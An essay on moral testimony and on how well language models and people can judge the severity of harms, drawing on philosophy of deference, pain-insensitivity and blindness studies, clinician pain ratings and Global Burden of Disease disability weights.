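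Howell raises another objection, that a moral belief adopted on someone else's word may not connect with the rest of a person's feelings and motives as a virtuous person's beliefs would. Fileva answers that a method can fall short of the ideal without being inappropriate. Crisp, in *Moral testimony pessimism*, claims only that relying on moral testimony is regrettable in one respect, so it could still be best overall.

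The remaining possible objection to moral deference is that it reduces people's autonomy. Fileva points out that people who defer still choose whom to trust. If deferring does reduce their autonomy, then deferring about plumbing does too, and anyone who makes this objection would have to explain why the loss matters only in morality.

Fileva thinks the presumption against moral deference comes from how Western societies seek moral truth. They treat finding it as everyone's job, so each adult has a duty, and not just a right, to use their own moral judgement. She calls this collective moral governance. It would explain why a diner can let a friend work out the tip but should at least try to think for themselves about whether a war is just, and why people happily leave physics to physicists. The presumption can give way when the stakes are high, and it is weaker in societies that look to elders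 or scripture for moral guidance.

She also argues that consulting everyone gives a better chance of reaching the truth than trusting one authority, who might be selfish. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no moral question, each with an independent 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 100 of the people instead copy the remaining one, the majority will be right only 60% of the time.

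This is a good reason for people to think before they vote, but it isn't a reason for an outsider to ignore the result. A model trained on many people's verdicts is in roughly the outsider's position, with two complications. First, ten thousand copies of one newspaper column amount to only one independent verdict. Second, if each person had only a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because they shared a prejudice, the majority would be right about 2% of the time.

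### The case for taking someone's word

Hills quotes Karen Jones's case of Peter, who is more like a judge who has not suffered a harm than Eleanor is. Peter sincerely opposes sexism, but on his own he recognises only blatant cases. He sometimes sees subtler ones once someone explains them, but he can't apply the lesson to new cases. When women tell him that some people who want to join their group are sexist, he often can't see why. Jones thinks he should believe them anyway. By Hills's standard Peter lacks understanding, but refusing the women's testimony would only make his judgements worse. Hills accepts that people with good reason to distrust their own judgement may defer to others.

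Optimists also question how different understanding is from knowledge. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that understanding why something is wrong is simply knowing enough about why it is. On this account, Eleanor's problem is that she knows very little about farming, and more testimony could fix that.

In Sliwa's example, Samir has a bad feeling about his best friend's new boyfriend and does not know whether to say so. He sees that honesty matters, and that speaking up could hurt his friend and damage the friendship, but he can't tell which consideration is weightier. Someone whose judgement he trusts tells him, correctly, that the reasons for telling the truth are weightier. Sliwa thinks Samir now understands what to do and why, even though he needed someone else to do the weighing.

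A collection of verdicts might teach Samir how to weigh honesty against friendship next time, though one piece of advice would not. For example, a trusted adviser might treat one cluster-headache patient before two kidney-stone patients, but not before five. If the adviser considers only numbers and severity, a headache patient counts for between two and five kidney-stone patients, and further verdicts would narrow the range. A judge can therefore learn the size of a harm from verdicts as well as from sufferers' own trade-offs, though whether that size is right depends on the adviser.

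David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that people ought, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so they are sometimes obliged to defer to someone with better moral judgement. If a doctor judges hard cases correctly 70% of the time and a colleague does so 90% of the time, deferring to the colleague cuts the doctor's risk of acting wrongly from 30% to 10%.

In *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, Reisner and Van Weelden (2015) challenge strict pessimists with the case of Gillian, who is shipwrecked among dangerous strangers and has to make one urgent moral decision after another. She can take either a device that shows her what a moral expert believes about each situation or a pill that speeds up her own reasoning but leaves her less likely to be right than the expert. A strict pessimist would presumably have to recommend the pill, which seems hard to defend when other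 people's lives depend on her choices.

McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, argues that moral and non-moral testimony pass on warrant (roughly, what makes a belief well founded) in the same way. Theorists of testimony disagree about whether hearers need independent grounds for thinking a speaker reliable, but McShane argues that the major theories on both sides support this conclusion.

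The optimists seem to have the better case when it comes to judging harms. Several of the strongest pessimist arguments concern the character of the person who defers, but a person can rate harms accurately without being virtuous. Hills's point about new cases is the exception, because a judge who cannot extend verdicts to new harms will get some of them wrong.

### Revising a view without founding one

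Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, explore a position between the two camps. Suppose ten friends split a restaurant bill. One of them works out a share of £17.88, then hears that the other nine all got £17.99. Their answers are a sign that the first friend miscalculated. On the view the paper explores, moral testimony can similarly give people a reason to be less confident in a moral judgement, or to suspend it, but never a reason to form one.

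This is hard to apply to a language model, because before training it has no moral judgements for testimony to revise. Read strictly, it would make every verdict a model gives illegitimate. But children also start from what adults tell them, and Hills notes wide agreement that children may trust moral testimony. A model could work out a verdict on a new case from general principles, then compare it with what people say about similar cases. That would use testimony much as Lee and colleagues allow, although the principles would still come from text.

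Lee and colleagues also suggest that hearers should give less weight to people who do not live by their own moral verdicts, partly because moral inquiry aims to get people acting rightly together. Sally and Bertie both say that eating meat is wrong and are equally reliable about morality, but Sally avoids meat while Bertie eats only steak and invests in factory farming. Lee and colleagues would give Bertie's word less weight, though they acknowledge that not everyone shares the intuition. The rule may have merits for moral life, but it would be a poor one for calibration, because if Bertie really is as reliable as Sally, discounting his word throws away good evidence.

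### Recognising an expert

Enoch's argument depends on finding someone with better judgement. Reisner and Van Weelden define a moral expert as someone whose moral beliefs are each significantly more likely to be true than a non-expert's. Gillian knows which devices contain an expert's beliefs because the example stipulates it. In real life, we can check a weather forecaster by waiting to see whether it rains, but there is no obvious way to check a moral adviser. This is the credentials problem, and Michael Cholbi has argued that nobody can identify moral experts.

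A non-expert who compares the adviser's verdicts with their own learns little from agreement and can't tell from disagreement who is wrong. Checking whether the adviser is consistent, knows the relevant facts and gets easy cases right helps somewhat, but an adviser could pass all these checks and still be badly wrong about hard cases. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a related explanation of why people distrust moral deference, which is that they distrust deferring to someone no better placed to judge than they are.

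Hills thinks the problem is less serious than it looks. An adviser needs only enough experience and judgement to be right about the question at hand, not about everything. General doubts about whether moral judgement is reliable also apply to one's own judgement, so they are no reason to prefer it to an adviser's.

The credentials problem is also worse for some questions than for others. It is mildest for comparing pains. If an adviser claims that cluster headache hurts more than labour, people who have had both can check. The problem is most serious for comparing very different kinds of harm, where a judge would also most like an expert. Nobody can check in the same way whether ten years of moderate pain is worse than an early death.

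Readers may still see a model as an expert. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which participants rated a language model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than a newspaper ethics columnist's. These ratings show how good the advice looked to readers, who face the credentials problem themselves, so they don't independently test whether the advice was right.

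### Testing a model for understanding

Hills's definition of understanding is unusually easy to turn into a test, because it consists of things a person can do. A test could start from the verdict that a hospital was wrong to leave a man without pain relief overnight, because he was in severe pain that it could safely have relieved. The similar case could be one in which the only drug available would probably have stopped his breathing.

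| Ability | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Answer questions about why a nurse thought it wrong |
| Explain the verdict in one's own words | Say why it was wrong, without reusing the nurse's wording |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Read the facts alone and give a verdict |
| Draw the conclusion in a similar case | Read about the dangerous drug and give a verdict |
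| Supply the reason for the verdict | Read the verdict and pick out the facts that justify it |
| Supply the reason in a similar case | Read the new verdict and explain what changed |

Asking a model to explain why hospitals should relieve pain would be a weak test, because it may have read thousands of such explanations. The tests on similar cases would be much more informative, especially if the new case is unlike anything in the training text and the change in the facts is easy to miss. Researchers already do part of this by testing whether models spot morally relevant details.

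Hills suspects that the six abilities may be enough for understanding when the verdict and the reason are both correct, though she also requires the person to judge them to be so. A model that passed a test of these abilities would meet most of her definition, but it might not make judgements at all. Sliwa would be less impressed, because she treats explaining well as evidence of moral understanding, not as what it consists in. She describes Julie, who reliably does the right thing and asks her friends perceptive questions, but can rarely explain her verdicts. A model might instead give excellent explanations but have poor judgement.

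None of the six abilities involves saying how wrong or how bad something is. A model could pass every test in the table and still be unable to tell whether a second night without pain relief doubles the harm. Passing would be good evidence that the model can recognize harms, some evidence that it can rank them, and almost no evidence that it can judge their size.

Sliwa also thinks that first-hand experience can improve moral understanding in ways that reasoning does not. Her example is George Orwell's account of watching an execution in Burma. On his way to the gallows, the condemned man stepped aside to avoid a puddle, and Orwell suddenly saw how wrong it was to kill a healthy, conscious person. Her claim differs from the argument that only those who have felt a harm can weigh it, because Orwell witnessed the harm but did not suffer it.

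The puddle is also a difficult case for the standard of stability. It adds almost nothing to the facts about what hanging does to a person, so a judge who already knew those facts arguably shouldn't change a severity rating after reading about it. Sliwa could reply that people who know the facts often underweight them, and that reading about the puddle corrects this. If so, vivid wording may sometimes improve a judgement even when it adds no information about the harm. But a change in the rating wouldn't by itself show that the judgement had improved, so someone would need another reason to think the first rating was too low.

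### People who take a model's word

When someone asks a model which of two harms is worse, they rely on testimony that has passed from sufferers to writers to the model. Whether they correct errors in the answer depends on how critically they treat it. Landes and colleagues ran three experiments on this with participants in the UK, using everyday dilemmas between selfish and altruistic options. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online.

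The first experiment had 189 participants, who read six dilemmas with four sentences of advice on each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote all of the advice, but some participants were told that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Participants marked what the person should do on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic). Selfish advice produced answers about 13 points more selfish than altruistic advice did. The supposed source did not significantly change this effect, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

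In the second experiment, 490 people answered a dilemma, tried a system called AdviceAI, and then answered the dilemma again after reading its advice. For half of them, the researchers had instructed AdviceAI to be useless. It told one participant, who had asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, to try daily interpretive dance and keep at least three kinds of potted plant. People rated the useless version −33.4 and the useful one 38.0 on a scale from −50 to 50. Everyone then read sensible advice from AdviceAI on the dilemma, and it was about equally persuasive whichever version they had tried.

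Answers changed by 18.5 points on average, but this figure overstates how far the advice persuaded people, because it counts movement in either direction and the experiment had no comparison group without advice. Landes and colleagues also chose this experiment's two dilemmas partly because the advice on them had worked in the first experiment.

The third experiment tested whether the reasons mattered. All 663 participants read selfish advice with good reasons, a neutral restatement of the dilemma instead of reasons, or absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated. Advice without reasons made answers 6.9 points more selfish, and advice with good reasons was not significantly more persuasive. Advice with absurd reasons made answers 6.9 points more altruistic, which the researchers had not predicted. They conclude that people defer to each piece of advice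 as long as it seems good enough. A separate study by Krügel and colleagues, using a dilemma about sacrificing people, also found that adding a justification did not make advice more persuasive.

The evidence that reasons make no difference is weaker than it sounds. The averages that Landes and colleagues report imply that advice with good reasons shifted answers by about 10 points, compared with 7 for advice without them. The experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. The restatement also reminded people that the laptop would sell for $300 online, which is the main reason for selling it there, so some may have been responding to a reason.

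The results are better evidence that people reject obvious nonsense than that they ignore reasons. They also come from dilemmas about laptops and used cars, and people might be more careful when asking about serious harms. But rejecting nonsense would do little to protect people from errors about how bad a harm is. They would notice if a model recommended potted plants for cluster headache, but probably not if it rated the headache half as bad as it is.

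## People who judge pains they have never felt

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain because of an inherited nerve disorder. Everything they know about how much a broken ankle hurts comes from what other people say and do, which makes them the closest human equivalent to a judge who has only testimony.

### Rating injuries without having felt one

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared people who have congenital insensitivity to pain with people who feel pain normally. According to *Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006), twelve patients took part. None of them grimaced, pulled away or felt any discomfort during long pinpricks, hard pinches, or exposure to temperatures of 0°C and 50°C.

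The participants judged other people's pain in three ways. They read short descriptions, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite, and rated the pain on a scale from 1 to 10. They judged pain from facial expressions. They also rated the pain in clips from a website of accident videos, including a gymnast falling from a bar and a boxer badly straining an ankle. In these clips they could not see the injured person's face or hear any cries.

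The patients rated the described injuries much as the controls did, and were about as likely to see pain in a face. But they rated the filmed injuries lower on average, disagreed more among themselves about them, and found them less upsetting to watch.

A language model usually works from written descriptions, and the patients did well with those. But people often hear how painful it is to have a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and anyone who grew up around people who dread the dentist knows roughly what rating to give. Viewers haven't heard how much a particular fall from a bar hurts, so they have to work out the pain from what happened to the body. The results suggest that people can learn from words how bad familiar injuries are, but are less able to learn from words how to estimate unfamiliar ones. The films differed from the descriptions in medium as well as familiarity, so the results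 don't establish this. A better test would ask people to rate an unusual injury described in words, without the victim's reaction. Researchers could give the same test to a language model.

Twelve patients are also too few to show that the two groups rated the descriptions equally. No matter how many controls take part, a study with twelve patients has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a large effect. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points on the ten-point scale, the study would probably have missed a true difference of half a point.

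The patients' judgments were compared with those of other observers, not those of the people who were hurt, so a match shows agreement with the public but not necessarily with sufferers. In *Empathie et douleur*, a French lecture reviewing the research, Danziger (2013) notes that observers systematically underestimate pain from facial expressions. Where the patients matched the controls, they may therefore have made the same mistakes.

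The patients' ratings also depended on how empathic they were. The two groups had similar scores on a questionnaire measuring how strongly people tend to share others' emotions. Danziger reports that patients with low scores clearly underestimated the pain in the filmed injuries, while those with high scores judged it correctly. Among the controls, empathy was unrelated to the ratings.

Perhaps people who have felt pain can roughly estimate other people's pain without trying, while people who haven't must make an effort to imagine it, and the more empathic ones make more effort. If so, being moved by harms may help some people judge them, even though the two abilities are different. But empathic patients may instead have paid closer attention to other people's injuries for years, and so learned more about them. This second explanation would give more reason to expect a model to judge harms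 well, because a model has read far more accounts of injury than any patient has heard. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations, and it may overstate how much empathy matters. In a sample of twelve, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so small studies that find a significant correlation tend to overestimate its size.

### Inference in place of resonance

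According to one popular theory, people understand another person's pain by resonance, running a faint copy of it in their own pain system. Brain scans lend the theory support, because some of the same areas become active when people feel pain and when they watch someone else in pain. If the theory is right, someone who has never felt pain should be unable to make that copy.

Nicolas Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron tested this by scanning 13 patients and 13 controls while they looked at injuries and pained faces. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two of the areas the theory relies on, became active in both groups. So activity there does not show that someone is replaying a pain of their own. The researchers suggest it may reflect how unpleasant the sight is.

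The groups did differ in other ways. In controls, more activity in these two areas went with more bodily arousal, but in patients it did not. In patients alone, higher empathy scores went with more activity in midline brain areas that Medical Xpress' *I feel your pain* (2009) links to inferring what other people feel. The researchers concluded that patients use inference to make up for the missing resonance. In a later lecture, Danziger argued from clinical experience that even people who have felt pain need a good deal of inference to understand another person's pain.

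This study had the same lead researcher as the first, so it is not an independent replication, and it had almost as few patients. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* raises another possible explanation for the scans, which is that the patients' brains developed differently because they never felt pain. If so, these patients may reveal little about how other people judge pain.

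Researchers can avoid this problem by temporarily reducing pain in people who normally feel it, but the results conflict. In one study, hypnosis that dulled people's own pain also weakened their brains' response to other people's pain. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, 45 people had a fake painkilling gel put on their right hand. They felt less pain in that hand, but their pain ratings and brain responses did not fall when they saw pictures of other people's right hands in pain. Both experiments test whether resonance matters from moment to moment. They can't show how someone would judge pain after a lifetime without it, because all the participants could remember feeling pain.

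The patients also have more than testimony to draw on. The insula and mid-cingulate cortex also respond to grief and social exclusion, and Jarrett suggests that patients may draw on feelings like these when they think about physical pain. They have presumably also been frightened, exhausted and sick. On Cath's scale, this might give them silver-standard knowledge of pain, since they know what it is like to want something to stop. A language model may never have experienced anything as bad. The patients therefore show that people who have never felt pain can judge many pains about as well as their neighbours, but not that a judge who has never felt anything unpleasant could do so.

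### What people born blind know about colour

Colour is a better test of what language alone can do, because nothing that people hear or touch resembles red. John Locke thought that a blind person could learn that marigolds are "yellow" without really understanding colour. The National Eye Institute (2021), a US government research agency, describes experiments that challenge this. People born blind knew that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and they knew why. Rosen reports in *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* that they were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. They understood how colour works but were less reliable on the arbitrary fact, which is almost the reverse of what Locke expected.

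One reason may be that sighted people rarely mention the colour of a banana. Pain might be similar. Hardly anyone writes down how much a stubbed toe hurts, so a reader may learn less about the most common pains than about dramatic ones.

Fine distinctions also seem hard to pick up from language. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. Other blind participants could mostly name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Similarly, someone could know that an injury is very painful but not use that knowledge when deciding whom to treat first.

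In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues studied how people infer details they have never been told. They had 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people guess how many colours each of 60 objects has. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, in which colour helps only one of the two serve its purpose. The researchers also asked a text-only version of GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. The table shows how closely the answers agreed, where 1 would mean that two sets of answers ranked the objects in the same order.

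| Comparison | All 60 objects | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The blind participants seem to have reasoned from what each object is for. One explained that fairy tale books are for children, and that colours grab a child's attention. The participants' guesses closely followed other people's ratings of how useful many colours would be for each object (a correlation of 0.82). A judge who has never been burned could similarly work out how much a burn hurts from its depth and where it is on the body, even if no one has described the pain of that burn.

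GPT-4 explained its answer about instruction manuals by describing "most I've seen", although it had never seen one. Its answers resembled people's across the full set of objects. Within pairs, where the differences are subtler, its answers agreed with those of the blind participants but not reliably with those of the sighted ones. One would expect this if language conveys the broad pattern of how things look but loses some of the detail.

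The figures in the table only measure whether two judges put objects in the same order. If GPT-4 had doubled every estimate, its scores would have been the same. So the experiment is decent evidence that someone can learn from language to rank things they have never perceived, but it is little evidence about whether they can judge how large the differences are.

### How well people judge pains they have felt

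Having felt pain does not seem to be enough to make people good judges of it. Nearly all nurses and doctors have felt pain, and they also see a great deal of it, but they often rate it lower than their patients do. In one study that Danziger's lecture reviews, emergency patients rated their pain 7.7 out of 10 on average, while the nurses who were about to treat them rated it 4.2. In another, of 738 patients who saw a family doctor about pain, the doctor's rating on a 100-millimetre scale was more than 20 millimetres below the patient's in 37% of cases and at least 40 millimetres below in 20%.

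Doctors underestimate pain most when it is severe and has no obvious cause. In one experiment, specialists in internal medicine read descriptions of patients with back pain and sciatica, including each patient's own pain rating. They still rated the pain lower than the patients had, especially when it was severe and a scan showed no slipped disc.

Doubting a patient's report of pain may sometimes be reasonable, since a few patients do exaggerate to get drugs. But visible damage is a poor guide to how much someone hurts, so a clear scan is a weak reason for doubt. Prejudice also affects how clinicians judge pain. In an Israeli study, Jewish doctors and midwives rated Bedouin women's labour pain lower than Jewish women's, although the two groups reported similar pain. A model trained on clinical writing could learn habits like these along with medical knowledge.

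Contact with people in pain can improve judgement but doesn't always. Danziger reports that relatives of people with chronic pain were better than a comparison group at estimating pain from faces, while physiotherapists who regularly treated such patients clearly underestimated it. Perhaps this is because relatives find out later how bad the pain was, which physiotherapists usually don't.

Even people who have had the same pain may misjudge it once it has gone. Psychologists call this the hot-cold empathy gap, the tendency of people in a calm state to underestimate how strongly feelings such as hunger, fear or pain affect people. Dieters who are not hungry, for example, underestimate how much hunger will change what they eat. *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren, 2015) attributes the gap to the limits of memory. People can recall what caused their distress,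 and that it was the worst they had ever felt, but they can't bring the feeling back.

If this is right, much of what people remember of a pain is what they could have written down, so their advantage over a careful reader shrinks once the pain stops. Accounts written long afterwards may also understate how bad the pain was, which would mislead anyone learning from them. But if people in pain judge it differently from people out of pain, that difference alone doesn't show which group is wrong. In studies of hunger, researchers can check predictions against what the dieters eat, but they have no such check on a rating of pain.

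Repetition can have a similar effect to the passing of time. In an experiment that Ruttan and colleagues cite, people who had heard a joke many times became worse at predicting how funny others would find it, because they did not allow for how much their own reaction had faded. Troy Campbell, who led that research, told Granados (2014, *More experiences make people less empathetic to the inexperienced, study finds*) that having had a first heartbreak doesn't mean you know how someone else will experience theirs.

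### Harsher judgement from people who have been through it

Experience often makes people more sympathetic. Ruttan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adults who had had acne felt more compassion for a teenager with acne, and people who had been abused as children said they would be more likely to step in if they saw a child being abused. In their own five studies, they tested whether this holds when the other person is not coping.

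The first study took place at a polar plunge in Chicago, where people jump into icy water in March. The 54 participants read a story about Pat, who is determined to take part but finds the cold unbearable while waiting and goes home. The researchers randomly assigned them to read it before their own plunge or within a week after it. Those who had already plunged felt less compassion and more contempt for Pat.

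The people who answered beforehand were in a heated waiting room, about to do the thing that Pat could not, so nerves as well as inexperience may have made them more forgiving. The second study dealt with some of these problems by randomly assigning people to judge someone who did badly on a tiring exam either before, during or after taking it themselves. People who had finished the exam were harsher than those who had not started or were still in the middle of it. The people in the middle also knew what the exam was like, so knowledge alone can't explain the harshness.

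The third study found that people who had got through a hardship judged it easier to overcome, and that this explained their harsher verdicts. In the fourth, they were harsher than inexperienced people towards someone who failed to cope but kinder towards someone who managed. The University of Florida summarises one of the experiments, in which 227 participants read about an unemployed man. In the last study, people predicted that those who had been through the same thing would be the most understanding of a failure.

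Most of these results are about how people feel towards someone who is struggling, not how severe they think the hardship is. Someone could accept that a divorce is agonising and still disapprove of a colleague who shouts at people during one. The third study is more relevant to severity, because people who had got through the hardship seem to have underestimated how hard it was to get through. They may also have been right about themselves, since people who survive something well are often those for whom it was less bad. Their accounts may then be honest but unrepresentative. Written testimony has the same bias if people who coped are more likely to write about it.

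### Forgetting how long a pain lasted

People remembering a pain also tend to lose track of how long it lasted, which psychologists call duration neglect. In the cold-water experiment, most people preferred to repeat the longer trial. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the water hurts at a steady 8 out of 10 for the first 60 seconds of both trials and at 6 for the extra 30 seconds of the longer one. Multiplying pain by time gives 8 × 60 = 480 for the short trial and 480 + 6 × 30 = 660 for the long one, which is 37.5% more. If people instead remember the average of the worst moment and the last moment, the short trial scores 8 and the long one scores (8 + 6) / 2 = 7, so the long trial seems milder even though it involved more pain.

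Under the same rule, a patient would give a one-hour cluster headache and a three-hour one the same overall rating if they had the same peak and ended the same way, even if the patient knew that one had lasted three times as long.

Anyone can avoid neglecting the duration of pain by using a record that patients made during their attacks. A researcher who has never had a headache can add up pain scores taken every ten minutes during an attack, and if total pain is the right standard, the result may be more accurate than the patient's own memory. A model could do the same calculation if someone gave it the scores. But most people who write about their pain do so afterwards, and a model that learned from their overall judgments would probably learn to neglect duration too.

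## Surveys that put numbers on ill health

Public-health researchers avoid duration neglect by keeping duration out of the judgement. In the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares how much health people lose to different diseases and injuries worldwide, respondents judge how bad a condition is. Researchers convert these judgements into a disability weight, from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death), then multiply it by how long the condition lasts.

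Most respondents have never had the conditions they judge, and they work from a few lines of text. Of the things people do on a large scale, this is probably the closest to what a language model does when someone asks it which of two harms is worse.

### How choices become weights

Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, developed the method for the study's 2010 round. With panels of medical experts, they described 220 health states in everyday words, giving the main symptoms and what someone in that state struggles to do, but mostly leaving out the cause. Respondents read about two imaginary people at a time and said which was healthier, making 379,492 choices in total.

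A choice shows only which state is worse. The researchers estimated how far apart the states are with probit regression, a statistical method that here treats disagreement as a sign of closeness. If two states are about equally bad, respondents should split evenly, and if one is far worse, nearly everyone should agree. Suppose 84% of people think A is healthier than B, and 69% think B is healthier than C. On the regression's scale these are gaps of 1 and 0.5, so A and C should be 1.5 apart, and about 93% of people should think A is healthier than C. The regression finds the positions that best fit all the choices at once.

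Agreement among respondents is an imperfect measure of how far apart two health states are in severity, because nearly everyone would rather lose one finger than two, however small the difference. Pairing states at random reduces this problem, since each state is also compared with many very different ones.

The regression's scale has no fixed point for death, so some respondents also compared two health programmes. In *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015), one programme prevents 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills them quickly. The other prevents a larger number, from 1,500 to 10,000, from getting an illness that isn't fatal but causes lifelong problems. Someone who thinks preventing 5,000 cases does as much good as preventing the 1,000 deaths is treating each case as a fifth as bad as death,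 which gives a weight of 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.2. In the 2010 round, the researchers asked about 30 states this way and used the answers to convert the whole scale.

For the 2013 round, *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added new surveys and estimated weights for 235 health states, some of which are listed below.

| State | Weight | 95% uncertainty interval |
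|---|---|---|
| Mild loss of distance vision | 0.003 | 0.001–0.007 |
| Blindness | 0.187 | 0.124–0.260 |
| Complete hearing loss | 0.215 | 0.144–0.307 |
| Severe low back pain with leg pain | 0.325 | 0.219–0.446 |
| Migraine | 0.441 | 0.294–0.588 |
| Terminal illness without medication | 0.569 | 0.389–0.727 |
| Severe episode of depression | 0.658 | 0.477–0.807 |
| Acute schizophrenia | 0.778 | 0.606–0.900 |

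Cluster headache has no entry of its own.

Researchers calculate the years lived with disability in a population by multiplying the number of people who have a condition by the share at each level of severity and by the weight for that level (von der Lippe, Devleesschauwer and colleagues, 2020, *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*). In a city where 1,000 people have epilepsy, a fifth of them might have at least one seizure a month (weight 0.552) and the rest fewer (0.263). In one year, the first group would lose 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.552 = 110 years of healthy life and the second 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.263 = 210. The total of about 320 years equals the loss from eight deaths among people who would otherwise have lived another 40 years.

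### From a panel of experts to the public

For the 1996 weights, a small group of health professionals judged 483 consequences of disease and injury. The argument for using professionals was that they know many conditions and can compare them. But Salomon and colleagues point out that a professional may unwittingly count the other illnesses that usually accompany a condition. They also cite the argument that in a democracy the public's views should inform public policy.

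The 2010 round surveyed 30,230 members of the public. Interviewers visited homes in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania and phoned people in the United States, and anyone could take part online. The 2013 round added 30,660 people from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, for a total of almost 61,000.

Some weights changed a lot between 1996 and the 2010 round. Blindness fell from 0.60 to 0.20 and infertility from 0.18 to 0.01, while untreated epilepsy rose from 0.15 to 0.42. The researchers had changed both the judges and the question, so the lower weight for blindness doesn't show that the professionals had made it look three times as bad as it is. In the 2010 round, members of the public said which person was healthier, and a blind person can be in excellent health. The 1996 exercise had not clearly separated health from wellbeing. Severity, as this reference uses the word,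 is closer to wellbeing, so a disability weight would be an imperfect standard for it even if the public judged health perfectly.

The public's answers were similar from place to place. Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the combined results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. The online respondents, 93% of whom had some higher education, largely agreed with people on Pemba Island in Tanzania, where 35% of respondents had no schooling. Respondents may have agreed partly because they all read the same short descriptions.

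Individuals were much less consistent than these averages. When 7,810 people saw the same pair of states at the beginning and end of a survey, only 71% gave the same answer twice, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Agreement on order but not on size

The questions about health programmes worked badly in the European surveys. If respondents care how many people a programme helps, far more should choose it when it prevents 10,000 cases than when it prevents 1,500. Haagsma and colleagues found that the share choosing it rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 points among the most educated. Many people seem to have answered at random. The researchers therefore set the scale for the 2013 weights using answers from the earlier online survey, whose respondents were volunteers and mostly highly educated.

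Even careful answers to these questions reveal little about mild conditions. The largest number offered is 10,000, so the smallest weight an answer can directly indicate is 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1, but a quarter of the 2013 weights are below 0.04. A person who thinks a condition deserves a weight of 0.09 will give the same answers as one who thinks it deserves 0.009.

Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016) show how much depends on this step. In *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, they calculated weights for the same states in four ways. The first used only paired comparisons, with "being dead" as one of the states. The second combined paired comparisons with the questions about health programmes. In the third, people rated states from 0 to 100. The fourth was a standard gamble, in which people say what risk of immediate death they would accept for a chance of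 a cure.

| Method | Mild infection | Terminal illness without medication | How many times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired comparisons only | 0.111 | 0.737 | 6.6 |
| Paired comparisons and health programmes | 0.232 | 0.370 | 1.6 |
| Ratings from 0 to 100 | 0.221 | 0.648 | 2.9 |
| Standard gamble | 0.208 | 0.461 | 2.2 |
| Global study, 2010 round | 0.005 | 0.519 | 104 |

All five methods rate the terminal illness as worse than the infection, but they differ widely on how much worse. Some of the Korean figures are hard to believe. The standard gamble result, for example, implies that people would accept about a 21% risk of immediate death to be rid of a mild infection. Of the four methods compared with the global weights, the second had the highest correlation (0.80), even though it squeezed every state into the range from 0.2 to 0.5. A language model could also correlate well with human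 weights and still be very bad at estimating how severe harms are.

Errors in the smallest weights can have large effects because mild conditions are common. If ten million people have a condition, raising its weight from 0.005 to 0.010 adds 50,000 years lived with disability every year. *Eliciting national and subnational sets of disability weights in mainland China* (2022) reports a survey of 468,541 people that was aimed at health workers. The Chinese weights raised China's estimated total of years lived with disability by 14.9%, to 177 million, even though they lowered the estimates for mental disorders, heart disease and several other major conditions. The increase came from common, mild conditions, and the researchers suspect it mostly reflects the method's difficulty in telling them apart.

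### When researchers rewrote the descriptions

Critics of the 2010 weights noticed that some descriptions left out important consequences of a condition. Before the 2013 round, the researchers revised 30 descriptions. They added the effects of social isolation to the descriptions of more severe hearing loss, and incontinence to those of spinal cord injuries.

| State | 2010 weight | 2013 weight |
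|---|---|---|
| Complete hearing loss | 0.033 | 0.215 |
| Complete hearing loss with ringing in the ears | 0.092 | 0.316 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, treated | 0.047 | 0.296 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, untreated | 0.440 | 0.623 |
| Spinal cord injury at the neck, treated | 0.369 | 0.589 |
| Spinal cord injury at the neck, untreated | 0.673 | 0.732 |

The first and third weights rose more than sixfold. The new European respondents can't explain much of the increase, because weights for states with unchanged descriptions hardly moved (the correlation between the rounds was 0.992).

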